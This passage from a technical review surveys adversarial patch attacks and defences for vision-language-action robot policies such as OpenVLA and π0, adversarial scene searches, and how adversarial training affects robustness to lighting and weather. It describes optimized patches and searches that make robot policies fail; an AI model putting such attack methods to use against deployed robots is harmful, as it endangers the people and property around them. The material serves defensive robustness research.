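None of these policies had trained on patches, so the test patches had no training size or position to match. The researchers fixed the patch's position for each group of tasks, away from the objects. Only the Long version of OpenVLA was tested with a patch computed on that same model. All the other results come from patches transferred from another model, which are usually weaker than an adaptive attack.

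This matters most for π0, which looks almost immune in the table. Its small drops there are weak evidence that it is robust. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) optimized patches against π0 directly in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, its success rate fell from 93.8% to 49.6% on the Goal tasks and from 81.0% to 32.8% on the Long tasks. Transferred patches can also do great damage to π0, as the one from FastWAM did in *One Patch, Many Policies*.

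Success also fell as patch size increased. The separately fine-tuned versions of OpenVLA-OFT had a success rate of 79.8% with a BridgeData patch covering 3% of the image, 61.5% at 5% (the size in the table), and 20.8% at 10%.

Tests with real robots support the same conclusion but are less detailed. Wang and colleagues ran 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects with a UR10e arm and one webcam, and the attack succeeded in more than 43% of them. Their main results give no figure for a random printed patch. *When Robots Obey the Patch* reports a small demonstration with three tasks, in which the robot failed every time regardless of the patch's position. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) describes another patch for policies that the attacker cannot inspect. It draws the policy's attention from the real robot arm to the patch.

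### What random patches do on their own

An unoptimized square of random noise on the table can also disturb a robot. For OpenVLA, most of the harm from this noise came on the Spatial tasks, where the failure rate rose from 15.3% to 28.8%. Wang and colleagues and *When Robots Obey the Patch* report identical figures for this random-noise control in every group of tasks, including the standard deviations. The figures seem to come from a single experiment, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

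A random square did more harm to π0 in *One Patch, Many Policies*, possibly because of its position. Wang and colleagues kept their patch clear of the objects, while the π0 test put the square directly under the object the robot had to pick up.

Domain randomization might recover most of the 17 points that π0 lost to a random square, because a policy trained on scenes with random squares can learn to ignore strange squares in general. To recover the further 52 points lost to the optimized colours, the policy would have to resist a pattern that was almost certainly absent from its training. The classifier experiments give little reason to expect this, though a large pretrained policy might behave differently from a small network trained on CIFAR-10.

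The transfer table has no random-patch results for π0 or OpenVLA-OFT, so some of the 6 to 8.5 points that π0 lost may not be due to the patch's optimization.

### Why varied data is only indirect evidence

OpenVLA's training data covered many rooms, objects and tasks, so its failures show that this amount of natural variety is not enough to stop an optimized patch. They show much less about domain randomization, for several reasons.

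People recorded the BridgeData demonstrations in a limited number of real places rather than sampling scenes from a distribution chosen to cover lights, textures and camera positions. Two properties that a simulator would vary separately may therefore always occur together. The versions of OpenVLA in the table were also fine-tuned on LIBERO, where the scenes are much more uniform, and this could have undone some of the original model's robustness.

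The studies also lack a control policy trained on less varied data, so we can't tell from their failure rates whether variety made the attack easier, harder or neither. Measuring the effect of variety would require a second OpenVLA trained on the same number of demonstrations from a single room. If a patch made both policies fail every time, variety would not have helped against that patch, but a small benefit might still show up with a smaller one.

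The two kinds of OpenVLA-OFT come closest to such a comparison. The version fine-tuned on all four groups of tasks had more varied data than the versions fine-tuned on one group each, yet it did worse under both patches. Overlap in the training data may be one reason for the result with the LIBERO patch, which came from a model fine-tuned on the Long tasks that the combined version had also seen. Among the separate versions, the one for Long tasks succeeded in only 3% of trials under this patch, while the other three succeeded in 43% to 66%. But the combined version also did worse under the BridgeData patch, so overlap on the Long tasks can't be the whole explanation. The extra variety was in the tasks, and nobody randomized the appearance of the scenes.

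Wang and colleagues suggested more varied training as a defence but did not test it. They noticed that some of their patches looked like a robot arm's joints, and suspected that the models had learned from too few robots and camera views. They proposed training on more scenes in which several robots interact. An engineer could also randomize the colour and shape of the simulated arm, which would make its usual appearance a less reliable cue.

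### Patches optimized again after the defence

Adversarial training has now been tested against adaptive patches on VLA policies, and the results show how much a test with a fixed patch can mislead. Zhang and colleagues protected OpenVLA-OFT with the defence of Xu and colleagues, which trains the visual encoder on optimized patches. They first tested it with patches computed on the undefended policy, then with adaptive patches computed on the defended policy. Both sets of patches had a budget of 50,000 optimization steps and appeared in both the main and the wrist camera.

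| Tasks | Undefended policy | Defended, old patch | Defended, new patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 22.2% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Long | 10.0% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

The defended policy fails more than half of the Long tasks against the new patch, although the defence seems to solve most of the problem on both groups of tasks when tested with the old one. The defence is still worth having, since its 43.8% success rate on Long tasks is more than four times the undefended rate, but testing with the old patch overstated its success by 41 points. A test of domain randomization that used only patches from another model could easily be wrong by as much.

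Attacking one camera at a time can be misleading in the same way. On the Goal tasks, the undefended policy succeeded in 88.8% of trials with a patch in only the main camera, 61.4% with one in only the wrist camera, and 22.2% with patches in both.

The method used to make the patch also matters. Zhang and colleagues gave the original OpenVLA the same defence and tried a second attack, which disrupts the policy's attention. On the Goal tasks, the defended policy succeeded in 60.4% of trials against the type of patch it had trained on and in 2.8% against the other. On the Long tasks, the figures were 27.6% and 1.0%. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, which also stabilizes the policy's attention, reached 74.6% and 73.0% on the Goal tasks. That defence comes from the same paper as the second attack, so its good result against that attack is less surprising than it looks. If training on one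 kind of optimized patch can fail against another, success against a single attack would not show that domain randomization works either.

Some of the learned robustness carries over to other tasks. Zhang and colleagues took the change the defence made to an encoder's weights on the Spatial tasks and added it to a Goal-task policy that had never trained on patches. The policy's success rate rose from 22.2% to 87.2% under the old patch and was 72.6% under a new one. Combining the changes from the Spatial and Object tasks, and rescaling them to their average length, raised these figures to 95.4% and 81.2%. Some of what the encoder learned about patches evidently didn't depend on the scenes used in training.

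They also printed patches and tested π0 on a real PiPER arm, with 100 trials for each of four tasks under each condition. Average success fell from 68.0% without a patch to 20.3% with one. Adversarial training on the task itself raised it to 48.5%, and the combined change from two other tasks raised it to 45.8%. The patches were optimized against the undefended policies, so patches optimized against the defended ones might lower success further. The results also don't include a random printed patch, so it is unclear how much of the 48-point drop came from having any coloured sheet in view.

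### A fair comparison

To find out whether domain randomization protects the mug robot, engineers could start with one pretrained policy and train four copies, using the same number of demonstrations and weight updates for each:

1. on ordinary scenes only;
2. on scenes with random lighting, textures, camera positions and distractors;
3. on the same random scenes, with squares of random colours added;
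4. on ordinary scenes with optimized patches.

The robot studies did not include the third copy. Its squares should have the sizes and positions available to the attacker, as in the experiment by Rao and colleagues. Otherwise, a poor result might mean only that the policy had never seen a square under the mug. Because the inner search makes the fourth copy take longer to train, the engineers should also repeat the comparison with equal computing time. Rao and colleagues found that equalizing computing time can reverse a ranking.

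The engineers should then attack each finished copy separately. They should add steps and restarts until the copy's success rate stops falling, since a ten-step attack made random patches look like a good defence on CIFAR-10. For π0 and similar policies, the gradient has to account for the refinement steps and the random starting noise. At least one further attack should use a different loss, and another should use no gradients. Each patch also has to work while the arm and the wrist camera move. After testing the patch sizes and positions used in training, they can try larger patches and new positions.

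Each trained copy of the policy should be tested with no patch, a random patch, and an optimized patch of the same size in the same place. The run without a patch measures nominal task success, which shows whether the training harmed ordinary performance. The difference in success between the random and optimized patches shows how much damage still comes from the choice of pixels. If domain randomization improves success only under the random patch, it has made the policy more robust to clutter but not to the attack.

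The comparison also needs enough trials. Suppose the ordinary copy succeeds in 24% of trials under attack and the randomized copy in 34%. The engineers would need about 320 trials of each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. This is easy in simulation, and the 500 trials per group that Wang and colleagues ran would be enough. With only a handful of real trials, the engineers could detect only a very large effect.

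Zhang and colleagues' experiment already has most of what this test requires, including new patches for each defended policy and equal attack budgets. To complete the test, they would only need to add a policy trained on randomized scenes and another trained on random squares.

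## Searching a simulator for scenes that make the model fail

An engineer can record which random scenes a detector gets wrong and then render more scenes like them. Adversarial domain randomization automates this search for hard scenes.

Khirodkar, Yoo and Kitani (2018), in *VADRA*, an early version of *Adversarial Domain Randomization*, replaced the fixed distribution P with one that changes during training:

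$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q_\omega}\big[L(\theta,x_\xi,y_\xi)\big]$$

The distribution q<sub>ω</sub> is the proposer, and ω stands for its adjustable settings, such as the probability of each lamp position. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw scene parameters from the proposer, which can start out uniform.
2. Render the scenes, read the correct answers from the simulator and train the model on them.
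3. Draw and render a second batch, and record the model's loss on each scene.
4. Adjust ω so that the proposer draws high-loss scenes more often, and return to step 1.

Engstrom and colleagues used a simpler, related method, worst-of-10 training, in which the losses on one image did not affect the draws for the next.

### How the proposer improves

Most simulators can't supply a gradient from the model's loss back to the position of a lamp. Khirodkar and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that needs only the losses themselves. For M scenes ξ<sub>i</sub> with losses L<sub>i</sub>, it moves ω in the direction

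$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(L_i-b)\,\nabla_\omega\log q_\omega(\xi_i)$$

where b is a baseline computed from earlier losses. Scenes with losses above b become more likely, and the others less likely. (The paper prints the reward as the negative of the loss, which would favour easy scenes. The min-max objective requires the sign used here.)

Suppose the lamp can stand to the left of the mug, to the right or behind it, and the detector's losses are 0.1, 0.2 and 2.4 respectively. The proposer has one score per position, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which start at 33% each. The step size is 0.5 and b is 0.9. If the proposer draws the lamp behind the mug, the update raises that position's probability to 51%. If it instead draws the lamp on the left, the update lowers that position's probability to 25%.

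Black-box optimization also works with any simulator. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, used a method called CMA-ES to attack VLA policies. It draws ten settings from a Gaussian distribution, runs the policy in each, then shifts and reshapes the Gaussian toward the most harmful settings. Liu and colleagues repeated this 50 times. They scored a setting ξ by

$$-\sum_{t}\cos\!\big(a_t^{\text{clean}},a_t^{\xi}\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[\text{task fails}]$$

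The sum measures how much the policy's actions differ from those in the undisturbed scene, which gives the search a signal even before any task fails. But a robot can reach the mug by another path, so different actions aren't necessarily wrong. A large λ therefore gives task failure the most weight.

If the image-making step is differentiable, the search can follow a gradient instead. Zakharov, Kehl and Ilic (2019), in *DeceptionNet*, trained a second network to control a set of differentiable image operations: new backgrounds, slight noise, elastic distortion and relighting. The relighting uses the Phong model, a simple shading formula in which the diffuse light on a surface has brightness

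$$w_d\,\max(0,\;n\cdot l)$$

Here n is the direction the surface faces, l is the direction of the light and w<sub>d</sub> is the strength of the diffuse light. If darker pixels on the mug raise the loss, the gradient shows which way to turn l to darken them. Each round first changes the second network to raise the loss, with the recognition network frozen, and then trains the recognition network on the altered images.

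A gradient shows how to change every scene parameter at once, whereas REINFORCE and CMA-ES have to estimate that direction from a few scores. In a simple renderer, however, a pixel switches abruptly from mug to box when the box moves in front of the mug, and that switch has no useful gradient. Gradient search therefore works better for light and colour than for object positions.

### Gains over uniform sampling

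Khirodkar and colleagues tested their method on car detection in two scenes from VIRAT, a set of surveillance videos. The proposer chose where to put cars, people and distractors in a simulated copy of each scene, while textures, poses and exact positions stayed random. The table gives average precision on real images.

| Training images per scene | Sampling | Scene 1 | Scene 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
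| 5,000 | Uniform | 96.5 | 88.1 |
| 5,000 | Adversarial | 97.6 | 94.7 |
| 10,000 | Uniform | 98.9 | 97.6 |
| 10,000 | Adversarial | 98.2 | 96.4 |

With 5,000 images, the search helped most in the second scene, where the edge of the image cuts off many cars. With 10,000 images, uniform sampling did better in both scenes. Each image contained about ten objects, and Khirodkar and colleagues explain that random placement had by then produced enough difficult cases. In this experiment, the search reduced the number of training images needed but did not improve the best result.

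In another test, the proposer controlled only which of 12 kinds of object appeared in each training image. It more often chose pairs that the classifier confused, such as cars and buses. Average accuracy on real photographs rose from 25.5% to 27.1%. Accuracy on bicycles rose from 3% to 12%, but accuracy on aeroplanes fell from 48% to 40%. Adding unlabelled real photographs to the training raised average accuracy much more, to 47.6% with uniform sampling and 50.5% with the search.

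Zakharov and colleagues found larger gains. Their random baseline used the same image operations as the search, within the same limits, but chose the settings at random. The first three rows of the table show classification accuracy and the last shows the average overlap between predicted and true regions, both out of 100.

| Test images | No variation | Random | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds | 56.6 | 83.1 | 90.4 |
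| LineMOD, photographs of 11 household objects | 42.9 | 53.1 | 95.8 |
| New photographs of three LineMOD objects | 63.1 | 77.2 | 99.0 |
| Cityscapes, street scenes | 19.8 | 22.3 | 27.5 |

Relighting was especially useful on LineMOD, where accuracy was 78.7% without it. But a robot that has to grasp an object also needs its orientation, and the search barely reduced the average orientation error, from 52.6 degrees with random variation to 51.9 degrees. Some of the gain in accuracy may also come from richer backgrounds, because the second network could learn to draw complicated patterns, while the random version used three standard kinds of noise.

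### Looking for changed behaviour

High loss is only one possible sign of a useful scene. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, instead compared how a policy behaves in a varied environment and in a fixed reference environment. They trained a discriminator, a small network that guesses which of the two a recorded run came from. The proposer's reward for parameters ξ is

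$$r(\xi)=\log D(\tau_\xi)$$

where τ<sub>ξ</sub> is the run and D is the estimated probability that it came from the varied environment. If the policy behaves the same in both, the discriminator can only guess, so D is about 0.5 and the reward about −0.69. The reward approaches zero as the runs become easy to tell apart. The policy itself trains only on the varied environments, with its ordinary task reward.

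In a simulated spacecraft-landing task, Mehta and colleagues varied the strength of the main engine from 8 to 20, with a reference value of 13. Uniform sampling produced a policy that failed with weak engines. Active domain randomization produced one that performed nearly as well as a policy trained only on a hand-picked range of 8 to 11. The proposer sampled almost uniformly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines. Once the policy performed well with those, the proposer moved to weak ones.

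Policies for two real robot arms did at least as well as those trained with uniform sampling, and their results varied less. These experiments all changed physical properties such as friction and motor strength, so they are only indirect evidence about camera images.

For the mug robot, the method's value would depend on which scene parameter changes. A new tablecloth shouldn't change the arm's path, so changed behaviour is a good warning sign. But if the mug moves, the arm should move differently, so the discriminator would reward the proposer for scenes the policy handles well. The discriminator could also miss a scene where the policy fails the same way it does in the reference scene.

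Automatic domain randomization, which shares the abbreviation "ADR", makes no comparison with a reference environment.

### Searches against VLA policies

*Eva-VLA* searched three sets of parameters separately: the three rotation angles of important objects; the position, radius and brightness of a light; and the position of an ordinary printed picture, such as a barcode, on the tabletop. The table gives failure rates in LIBERO, averaged over its four groups of tasks. Each pair lists the rate for random settings first and the rate for searched settings second.

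| Policy | Undisturbed | Object rotation | Light | Position of picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56.0% / 83.0% | 38.0% / 63.0% | 33.0% / 71.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42.0% / 68.0% | 26.0% / 48.0% | 21.0% / 56.0% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% / 88.0% | 12.5% / 34.5% | 14.3% / 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 4.0% | 35.0% / 86.0% | 5.0% / 12.0% | 12.0% / 46.0% |

Searching for lighting that makes π0.5 fail found little. A badly placed picture caused many more failures, even though nobody had optimized its colours and the search varied only two numbers. The harmful settings seem to occupy a small part of the range. When Liu and colleagues widened the search's final distribution tenfold, the failure rate of π0.5 on the Spatial tasks dropped from 75% to 17% for pictures and from 98% to 18% for rotations.

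However, the random column is an unfair baseline for the search because it averages over random settings, and the worst setting is bound to be worse than the average one. A fairer baseline would be the worst of 500 random settings, the number CMA-ES tried. With only two coordinates to choose, random sampling might come close to the search's result.

Liu and colleagues then trained π0.5 on the scenes they had found. Its worst-case failure rate fell from 85.8% to 56.8% for rotations, from 12.3% to 6.3% for lights and from 45.5% to 24.3% for pictures. Its failure rate in undisturbed scenes rose only from 4.0% to 5.0%. They compared this policy only with the original one. To learn whether the search itself helped, they would also need to compare it with a policy trained on equally many random rotations, lights and picture positions.

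### Testing and training have different requirements

A search meant for testing needs only to find whether the model fails. In *LychSim* (2026), a simulator for vision research, an "adversarial examiner" moves the camera around an object to find the views in which a segmentation model outlines it worst.

*Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a grid to find where a distractor causes the most failures. It divides the allowed area into cells, runs the policy several times with the distractor in each cell, and passes the cells with high failure rates to a stage that tries to fix the failures. Because the distractor's position has only two coordinates, a grid can cover the whole area without a proposer.

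Chance alone can make a cell look like a blind spot in such a test. Suppose the policy fails 10% of the time wherever the distractor stands, and an engineer tests 100 cells with ten runs each. There is a 72% chance that at least one cell shows four or more failures. The engineer should therefore rerun the cells selected for their high failure counts and count only the new runs.

Broader tests can suggest which parameters are worth searching. *RoboLab* (2026) varied scenes and estimated which settings were associated with success, but did not search for the worst case. The policies it tested succeeded in 90–100% of trials under different shadows, colour temperatures and 500-fold changes in brightness. New backgrounds and table textures reduced success by less than 5%, but success often depended on keeping the wrist camera close to its usual pose. An engineer with similar policies should probably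 search camera poses before lighting.

To train a VLA policy on the scenes that a search finds, engineers also need successful demonstrations in them. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) presents Q-DEG, which searches 25 parameters covering object positions, camera pose, light position and colours, then fine-tunes the policy on its own successful runs in the difficult scenes. Each successful run proves that the task was possible and supplies the actions to copy. Scenes that the policy never solves provide no training data, so the method works best on scenes that it solves occasionally.

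Retraining can also change which scenes the model fails on, so engineers should test the retrained policy with a new search, just as they should test a patch defence with new patches.

### Impossible scenes and repeated scenes

A search that maximizes a detector's loss may hide the target, because that is the easiest way to make the detector fail. If the target is a mug, the search may switch off the lamp, turn the camera to the wall or put a box in front of the mug. The simulator still reports the mug's true coordinates, so the detector trains on images that don't show where the mug is, and at best learns to guess an average position.

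Wrong answers cause a similar problem. If the search moves the mug but replays an old demonstration, the loss is high because the recorded actions are wrong for the mug's new position. Suppose 1% of scenes have wrong answers, and these scenes have the highest losses. Uniform sampling then gives training data with 1% wrong answers, but training on only the 5% of scenes with the highest losses raises that to 20%.

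Mehta and colleagues ran into the first problem when they let engine strength go as low as 6. Below about 8, the spacecraft almost always hit the ground too fast. The proposer concentrated on those strengths, and the policy learned badly. They fixed this by narrowing the range, and the proposer's choices had shown them which values to exclude.

The usual precaution is to limit the parameters. Zakharov and colleagues kept the ambient light at 0.6 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, so the second network couldn't black out the object. Q-DEG repairs scenes instead. If the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate and the search has moved them far apart, an optimization step moves the objects only as far as needed to put the bowl next to the plate again.

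In *Eva-VLA*, π0.5 had an 86% failure rate on rotated objects, but some of those failures may come from scenes that no policy could solve. Liu and colleagues allowed every orientation, to include accidents such as a knocked-over cup, and their main text doesn't describe any check that the robot could still complete the task.

A search can also return nearly the same scene repeatedly, because the model's average loss over proposed scenes is highest when the proposer puts all of its probability on the single worst one. If that scene has glare, the model trains on glare until another kind of scene produces a higher loss. The proposer then switches to that kind, and the model may forget what it learned about glare.

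Mehta and colleagues reduced this risk by using 10 or 15 proposers at once. Each update moved the proposers toward higher rewards and pushed similar ones apart. Q-DEG keeps an archive of diverse failures. Zakharov and colleagues trained on the original images alongside the altered ones, which consistently improved their results.

### Changing what the search maximizes

Limits and repairs work only for problems that the engineers foresee. Another approach is to replace the maximum in the objective. For example, suppose a detector looks for a mug in 100 equally likely scenes. In 94 of them, the mug is in plain view and the loss is 0.1. In four others, glare raises the loss to 1. In the last two, a box hides the mug completely, and the loss is 10, which no model could improve on. The average loss is 0.33, but the maximum is 10 because of the two impossible scenes.

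Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, averaged over the worst fraction ε of scenes, which is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) described earlier. In terms of losses, with L<sub>ξ</sub>(θ) for the loss in scene ξ, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\big[L_\xi(\theta)\;\big|\;L_\xi(\theta)\ge c_\varepsilon(\theta)\big]$$

The threshold c<sub>ε</sub> is the loss that a share ε of the scenes reach or exceed. In each round, EPOpt drew 240 environments at random, without a proposer, ran the policy once in each, and trained only on the worst share ε of the runs, which was 24 runs when ε was 0.1. Rajeswaran and colleagues used all 240 runs for the first 100 rounds because starting with only the worst ones made learning unstable.

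They tested this on a simulated one-legged hopper with varying body mass, friction and joint properties. The table gives the hopper's total reward over a grid of test environments.

| Share of runs used in training | Average reward | Reward at the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,224 | 1,354 |
| 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 |
| 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 |
| 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 |
| 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 |
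| One fixed environment, no variation | 1,710 | 414 |

Using the worst 10% of runs more than doubled the reward at the 10th percentile and lowered the average by only 5%. The reward rose less in the very worst environments, from 1,198 to 1,618 at the 5th percentile.

In the mug example, the worst 5% are the two impossible scenes and three scenes with glare, and their average loss is 4.6. Averaging spreads the training over several scenes but still includes the impossible ones. If 5% of all scenes were impossible, they would make up half of the worst 10%.

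Robey and colleagues allowed the model to fail on a small share ρ of perturbations:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min\big\{u:\;\mathbb{P}_{\delta}\big(L(\theta,x+\delta,y)>u\big)\le\rho\big\}\Big]$$

For each image, u is the lowest value that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction ρ of random perturbations. For the 100 scenes, setting ρ to 5% gives a u of 1, which is determined by the glare. The hidden mugs no longer affect u because they make up only 2% of the scenes.

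That advantage partly disappears in training. The formula is hard to optimize directly, so Robey and colleagues minimized an upper bound on it, CVaR, which is the average of the worst share ρ of losses. CVaR includes the cases that the formula ignores.

The permitted failures can also be the ones an attacker looks for. On CIFAR-10, the model trained by Robey and colleagues withstood at least 99% of random perturbations on 88.6% of images, compared with 82.3% for a model adversarially trained with PGD. Its accuracy on undisturbed images was also higher, at 93.8% versus 84.4%. But under an optimized attack, its accuracy was 0.7%, while the adversarially trained model's was 47.1%. A small failure probability is a sensible target for variation in lamps and tablecloths, but it gives almost no protection against someone who can choose the perturbation.

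Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, dealt with impossible scenes by maximizing regret, the gap between what a policy achieved and what it could have achieved. Their method, PAIRED, estimates this gap with a second policy:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\xi,\,\pi'}\;\big[U_\xi(\pi')-U_\xi(\pi)\big]$$

U<sub>ξ</sub> is the total reward in environment ξ, π is the policy the engineers want to train, and π′ is the second policy. The proposer and π′ both train to increase the difference, while π trains to reduce it. In an impossible scene both policies fail, so the difference is zero and the proposer gains nothing. In the mug example, the regret is zero for the hidden mugs, but it is 0.9 under glare if another detector could reach a loss of 0.1.

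Regret also tends to make the scenes gradually harder. If a faster solution earns more reward, the proposer gains most from the easiest scene that π′ solves and π does not. As π improves, the proposer has to find harder scenes.

Dennis and colleagues trained agents to cross grid worlds in which the proposer placed the obstacles. When the proposer only minimized the agent's reward, it learned to build mazes with unreachable goals. The table gives success rates in two human-designed mazes that no agent had trained on, with 50 trials per method.

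| Training | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |
| Proposer minimizes reward | 10% | 0% |
| Proposer maximizes regret (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |

PAIRED's regret estimate depends on the second policy, π′. If neither policy can solve a scene yet, the estimate is zero even when the scene is solvable, so the proposer earns no reward for proposing it again. Dennis and colleagues prove that π minimizes its worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the proposer and π′ respond optimally together, but training may never reach one.

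For the mug robot, the second policy would have to use the same camera images. A program that reads the mug's coordinates from the simulator could pick up a mug hidden behind the box. Its success would make the regret high, so the search would go back to choosing scenes with hidden mugs.

### Which patches a search can reach

Even a perfect search can find only patches that its scene parameters can express. *Eva-VLA* moved ordinary pictures around the table, so its search could find that a barcode in a certain place stops the robot, but it could not produce a new pattern. Liu and colleagues tested the retrained π0.5 on the kinds of change they had searched, which did not include optimized colours.

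Q-DEG varies the table's colour with three numbers for red, green and blue, so it cannot produce the visitor's sheet of coloured noise either. DeceptionNet comes closer to producing it, because its background operation can draw detailed patterns around an object. However, the pattern can change with every image, whereas a printed sheet stays the same as the camera moves. Zakharov and colleagues did not test their models against optimized patches.

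Engineers could add a printable square to the simulator and treat its 7,500 colour values as scene parameters. CMA-ES would then have to estimate about 28 million numbers describing how those values vary together, using only a few scores per round. REINFORCE would have to estimate which of the 7,500 values affected the loss, using only one loss per scene.

The search becomes practical when the gradient can be computed from the model through the renderer to a square patch in the scene. The search then uses expectation over transformation, a method from Athalye and colleagues, to average that gradient over random lamps, camera positions and tablecloths. Training the model on the optimized patches would be adversarial training, with domain randomization supplying the scenes around them.

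## Whether adversarial training helps with ordinary changes of scene

Min-max training against optimized perturbations doesn't guarantee that the mug robot can cope with a new lamp or tablecloth, because such changes lie outside the usual pixel-bounded perturbation set. In experiments, adversarial training has helped a great deal with noise and blur. It has helped less reliably with changes in lighting, colour and geometry, and has sometimes made models worse at handling them.

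### Fine detail and smooth changes

Spatial frequency explains part of this pattern. Any image is a sum of waves. Broad, low-frequency waves describe gradual changes, such as one side of the table being brighter than the other. High-frequency waves alternate every few pixels and describe fine detail, such as wood grain. Natural images are strongest at low frequencies, while pixel noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so the noise mostly disrupts fine detail. Fog and reduced contrast mostly alter the low frequencies.

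In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) compared three CIFAR-10 networks, one trained ordinarily, one trained with Gaussian noise, and one trained adversarially. They added a wave pattern of fixed strength to the test images, one frequency at a time. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two did far better at high frequencies but somewhat worse at the lowest. When the images instead had random noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

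Suppose the mug is 60 brightness levels darker than the table, and its glaze has a fine grain that varies by 5 levels. With an ε of 8, an attacker can erase the grain but can only reduce the difference between mug and table to 44. Adversarial training therefore teaches the detector to rely on that larger difference and ignore the grain. Fog that halves the contrast reduces the difference to 30, which is lower than the attacker could make it, and the detector has no other cue to use.

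The table gives the networks' accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five levels of severity. It also includes a network trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image edits. Yin and colleagues removed brightness and contrast edits from the mixture because the test included those changes.

| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
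| Undisturbed | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Average of all 15 changes | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy by almost four points, but it scored 8% worse on the benchmark's measure, which divides each error rate by the ordinary network's. This measure gives a large weight to increases from a low error rate, and the error rate under changed brightness rose from 5.1% to 13.0%. AutoAugment, which trains on varied random edits, did better than ordinary training on every change except pixelation, so it was the better preparation here.

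Frequency doesn't fully explain robustness. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog dropped from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry so much of an image's information. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) still describes the same basic trade-off, in which models that rely on low frequencies handle high-frequency noise better and low-frequency noise worse.

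This account doesn't apply neatly to camera movement. Sliding an image sideways shifts the peaks of each wave without changing the wave's strength, and a real change of viewpoint also reveals new sides of objects.

### Robots in sunlight, autumn and darkness

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known warning for robotics. Its wheeled robot followed a person from about one metre away, and the person switched it on and off with gestures, which were recognized by a pretrained image classifier fine-tuned on 1,825 photographs. The researchers trained three versions of the classifier with a single gradient step per image and an ε of 0, 1 or 2, where 0 means ordinary training.

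They counted mistaken gestures that switched the robot on or off in seven scenarios. The three versions made 2, 2 and 18 of these mistakes. In the three scenarios with direct sunlight or artificial light, the first two versions made none and the third made five. The third version also made 13 mistakes in the other four scenarios, so the results don't show that it was particularly weak to lighting. The third version's accuracy on undisturbed validation images was only 71.9%, compared with 98.4% after ordinary training.

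A second network turned laser scans into driving commands. Lechner and colleagues trained three versions with a mathematical guarantee that they would never drive forward when the scan showed an obstacle within 20 cm, each using a stricter definition of such a scan than the last. The ordinary version, trained without the guarantee, completed all seven driving scenarios, while the guaranteed versions completed five, four and none. However, an attacker could make the ordinary version drive toward a large object 10 cm away.

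The gesture classifier made what the researchers call transient errors, which are isolated and occur in all kinds of situations. The laser network made conditional errors, which cluster in one kind of situation. With the two looser definitions, it failed only while driving forward, in situations close to those where the guarantee forbade driving forward. (A third type, the systematic error, affects every input.) Averaging over several frames might smooth out transient errors, but it won't help a robot that fails every time it enters a narrow hallway.

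Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) returned to the question in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, testing 456 models, some with larger networks or newer training methods. To test ordinary changes of scene, they trained networks to steer a car on recordings from summer and winter, then ran each network 100 times in summer, winter, autumn and night conditions in a simulator built from real recordings. Adversarial training made driving significantly worse in autumn and at night, the two conditions not used in training, and especially in autumn. Even in summer and winter, no network trained with the largest perturbations drove safely, although most networks trained without adversarial perturbations completed all 200 runs without leaving the road.

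The gesture task gave a more hopeful result. The researchers collected 459 new images to represent real use. Adversarial training with an ε of 8 cut the accuracy of ResNet50, the type of classifier used in 2021, from 93.5% to 51.8% on these images. A vision transformer with 304 million parameters scored 85.9% after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training that also perturbed the network's weights. The difference is within the variation between training runs, but the large model did not lose accuracy. The highest score, 94.1%, came from a smaller transformer with ordinary training.

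Lechner and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the harm adversarial training did to ordinary performance still outweighed the robustness it added, but their driving networks had at most 7.7 million parameters. The part of π0 that generates actions has 300 million alone, and developers can now start from a policy that already performs well.

### RobustVLA's seventeen disturbances

Guo and colleagues used such a policy for RobustVLA. They tested it in LIBERO under 17 disturbances:

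- **Actions (5):** uniform noise, Gaussian noise, a constant offset, random extreme values and sudden spikes.
- **Camera images (6):** Gaussian noise, dead pixels, blur, colour changes, rotation of up to 20 degrees and shifts of up to 15% of the image's size.
- **Environment (3):** pushes on the robot, three irrelevant objects near the target or goal, and lights whose direction changed every three simulation steps.
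- **Instructions (3):** different words, different sentence structure, and distracting or garbled text.

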